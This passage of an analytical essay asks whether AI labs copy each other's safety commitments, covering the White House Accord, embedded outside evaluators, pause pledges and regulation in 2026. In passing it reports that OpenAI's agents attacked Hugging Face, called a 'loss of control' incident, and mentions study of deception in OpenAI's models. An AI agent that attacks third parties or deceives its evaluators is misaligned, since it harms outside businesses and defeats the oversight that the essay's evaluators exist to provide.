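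OpenAI also accepted an obvious financial cost when Altman said it would not sell shares to the public in 2026. He said the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Berkowitz reports that this dashed hopes for a blockbuster sale. But OpenAI's agents had just attacked another business, so it may have had other reasons to delay the offering, and delaying a share sale does not by itself slow model development.

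### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls and reviews by independent auditors or evaluators. The Accord contains no penalties for a company that falls short and no limit on the speed of development. Under Gan's payoffs, a voluntary pledge to slow down together would not hold even if the companies had made one.

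The Accord had some effect on how the companies described their actions. Anthropic cited both Amodei's essay and the Accord when it admitted METR. OpenAI presented its four assessors as supporting its commitments under the Accord and, as Mowshowitz observes, did not mention Altman's promise of 12 September. He finds it plausible that the programme satisfies the Accord, although it falls short of the promise. In September, OpenAI had a standard of employee-like access to match. By November, it could point to a weaker standard agreed by six companies. A common agreement can bring in companies that would not otherwise have acted, but it can also give a follower a lower target than the leader had set.

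In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says outside testers can find faults but "can't change companies' behavior" on their own. She warns that evaluations may become a "checkbox exercise" unless someone makes companies fix those faults. A developer could therefore fully match a rival's use of outside evaluators without changing its models or release dates.

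The pressure that carries penalties has come from government. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, has opened an industry-wide investigation. California sued OpenAI in the same week that the company announced its assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

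### Cheap steps and costly restraint

| First move | Main cost to the first mover | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (Anthropic, 2023) | Staff time to write it, and the safeguards it called for | Eleven companies published similar frameworks; some installed similar safeguards |
| Pledge to pause if safeguards are not ready (Anthropic, 2023) | Possible loss of its place in the race | OpenAI adopted a comparable rule on paper; Anthropic dropped its own pledge in 2026 |
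| Outside evaluators with employee-like access (Anthropic, 2026) | Risk of leaks and of unfavourable findings | OpenAI promised the same within hours, and delivered narrower access after two months |
| Paused training and a shelved release (OpenAI, 2026) | Weeks of training and a planned product | Several released new models; Anthropic paused some work after its own accidents |

Rivals quickly matched documents and promises, partly matched access, and did not visibly match delay. This is roughly what the models predict for followers that each look after their own payoff. When a step requires almost no sacrifice, a little pressure from customers or officials is enough to make a follower take it, so the frameworks that eleven companies published are very weak evidence of how they would respond if the leader accepted a six-month delay. But four cases, with two companies in most of the leading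 roles, can't establish a pattern, and OpenAI's pauses were too short and too easy to reverse to test whether a rival would match a serious one.

Waiting has also become more expensive. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic entered into computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them lasting years. A company that has to pay for chips whether or not it trains on them saves less by slowing down, and its investors put in money expecting it to move fast. The contracts do not force it to race, because it could use the chips for safety research or to serve customers, but they make a long pause look more expensive each quarter.

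One response is for the leader to start with moves that carry little risk for it. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a laboratory publish who can stop a training run or a release, who is accountable for going ahead, and how long it takes to build a system compared with checking it. A company could do this alone within a week, without slowing down or revealing what its models can do. In support, they examine fifty older control mechanisms, from football referees to the cord that lets any Toyota worker stop the production line, and find that almost all began as one rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest.

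That is encouraging, but the examples are practices that caught on. Rules that one party adopted and everyone else ignored have mostly gone unrecorded, so we can't use the list to estimate how often a first move succeeds. Since publishing such facts doesn't slow the leader, it gives rivals no new reason to slow down. The value of publishing them would come from what employees, journalists and regulators did with the information.

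Steps that demand little of a company can lead to stronger requirements through the law. Anthropic says, as do Williams and Freund, that the early frameworks helped shape California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for AI. Companies that had not published a framework then had to. This may be the most important effect of Anthropic's first move, and it didn't depend on any rival choosing to follow. The legal requirements are weaker in content, though, because they leave companies considerable freedom over what to put in their frameworks.

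### Other reasons rivals might have followed

The prospect of regulation may have influenced the companies before any law passed. In September 2026 members of Congress were asking to stay in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Three days after Altman's promise, OpenAI backed the FRONTIER act, a bipartisan House bill that would require leading laboratories to embed outside evaluators. A company that expects such a law loses little by starting early and gains some influence over the rules. But a company that only wanted good publicity would not go as far as supporting a binding law, which would remain in force after the publicity faded.

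Publicity explains how quickly the companies replied better than it explains what they did afterwards. Agreeing with Amodei on 12 September required no sacrifice from Musk or Hassabis, and it spared them from being the ones who had refused. If companies wanted only attention, they would probably promise a lot and then do as little as they could once attention moved on. OpenAI's narrower programme partly fits this pattern, but it still lets outsiders examine unreleased models and publish unfavourable findings, which is a real risk for a company that California is suing.

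The accidents are harder to separate from Anthropic's influence. OpenAI had already worked with METR on the Hugging Face attack and with Apollo on deception in its models, so it might well have invited them back even if Amodei had written nothing. But OpenAI did not announce embedded evaluators in the two months after the attack, then promised them two and a half hours after Anthropic did. The timing suggests that Anthropic's move determined when OpenAI made its promise and what it promised, even if the accidents had already made some such promise likely. The evidence that Anthropic's move shaped the programme OpenAI delivered is weaker, since OpenAI chose different terms and gave the Accord as a reason.

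The leaders of these companies also shared many beliefs before any of them moved. Hassabis had proposed an American standards body in July 2026, and according to Rubio-Licht, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing one before the September essay. Around the time Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, Semafor reported that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind doubted that any one company could slow down without regulators. People who read the same research and fear the same outcome will often take similar steps without responding to one another. When one leader does sway the others, it may be through argument rather than commitment. When Altman and Hassabis replied to Amodei on 12 September, they could read his essay, but METR's team would not start work under the new arrangement for another month.
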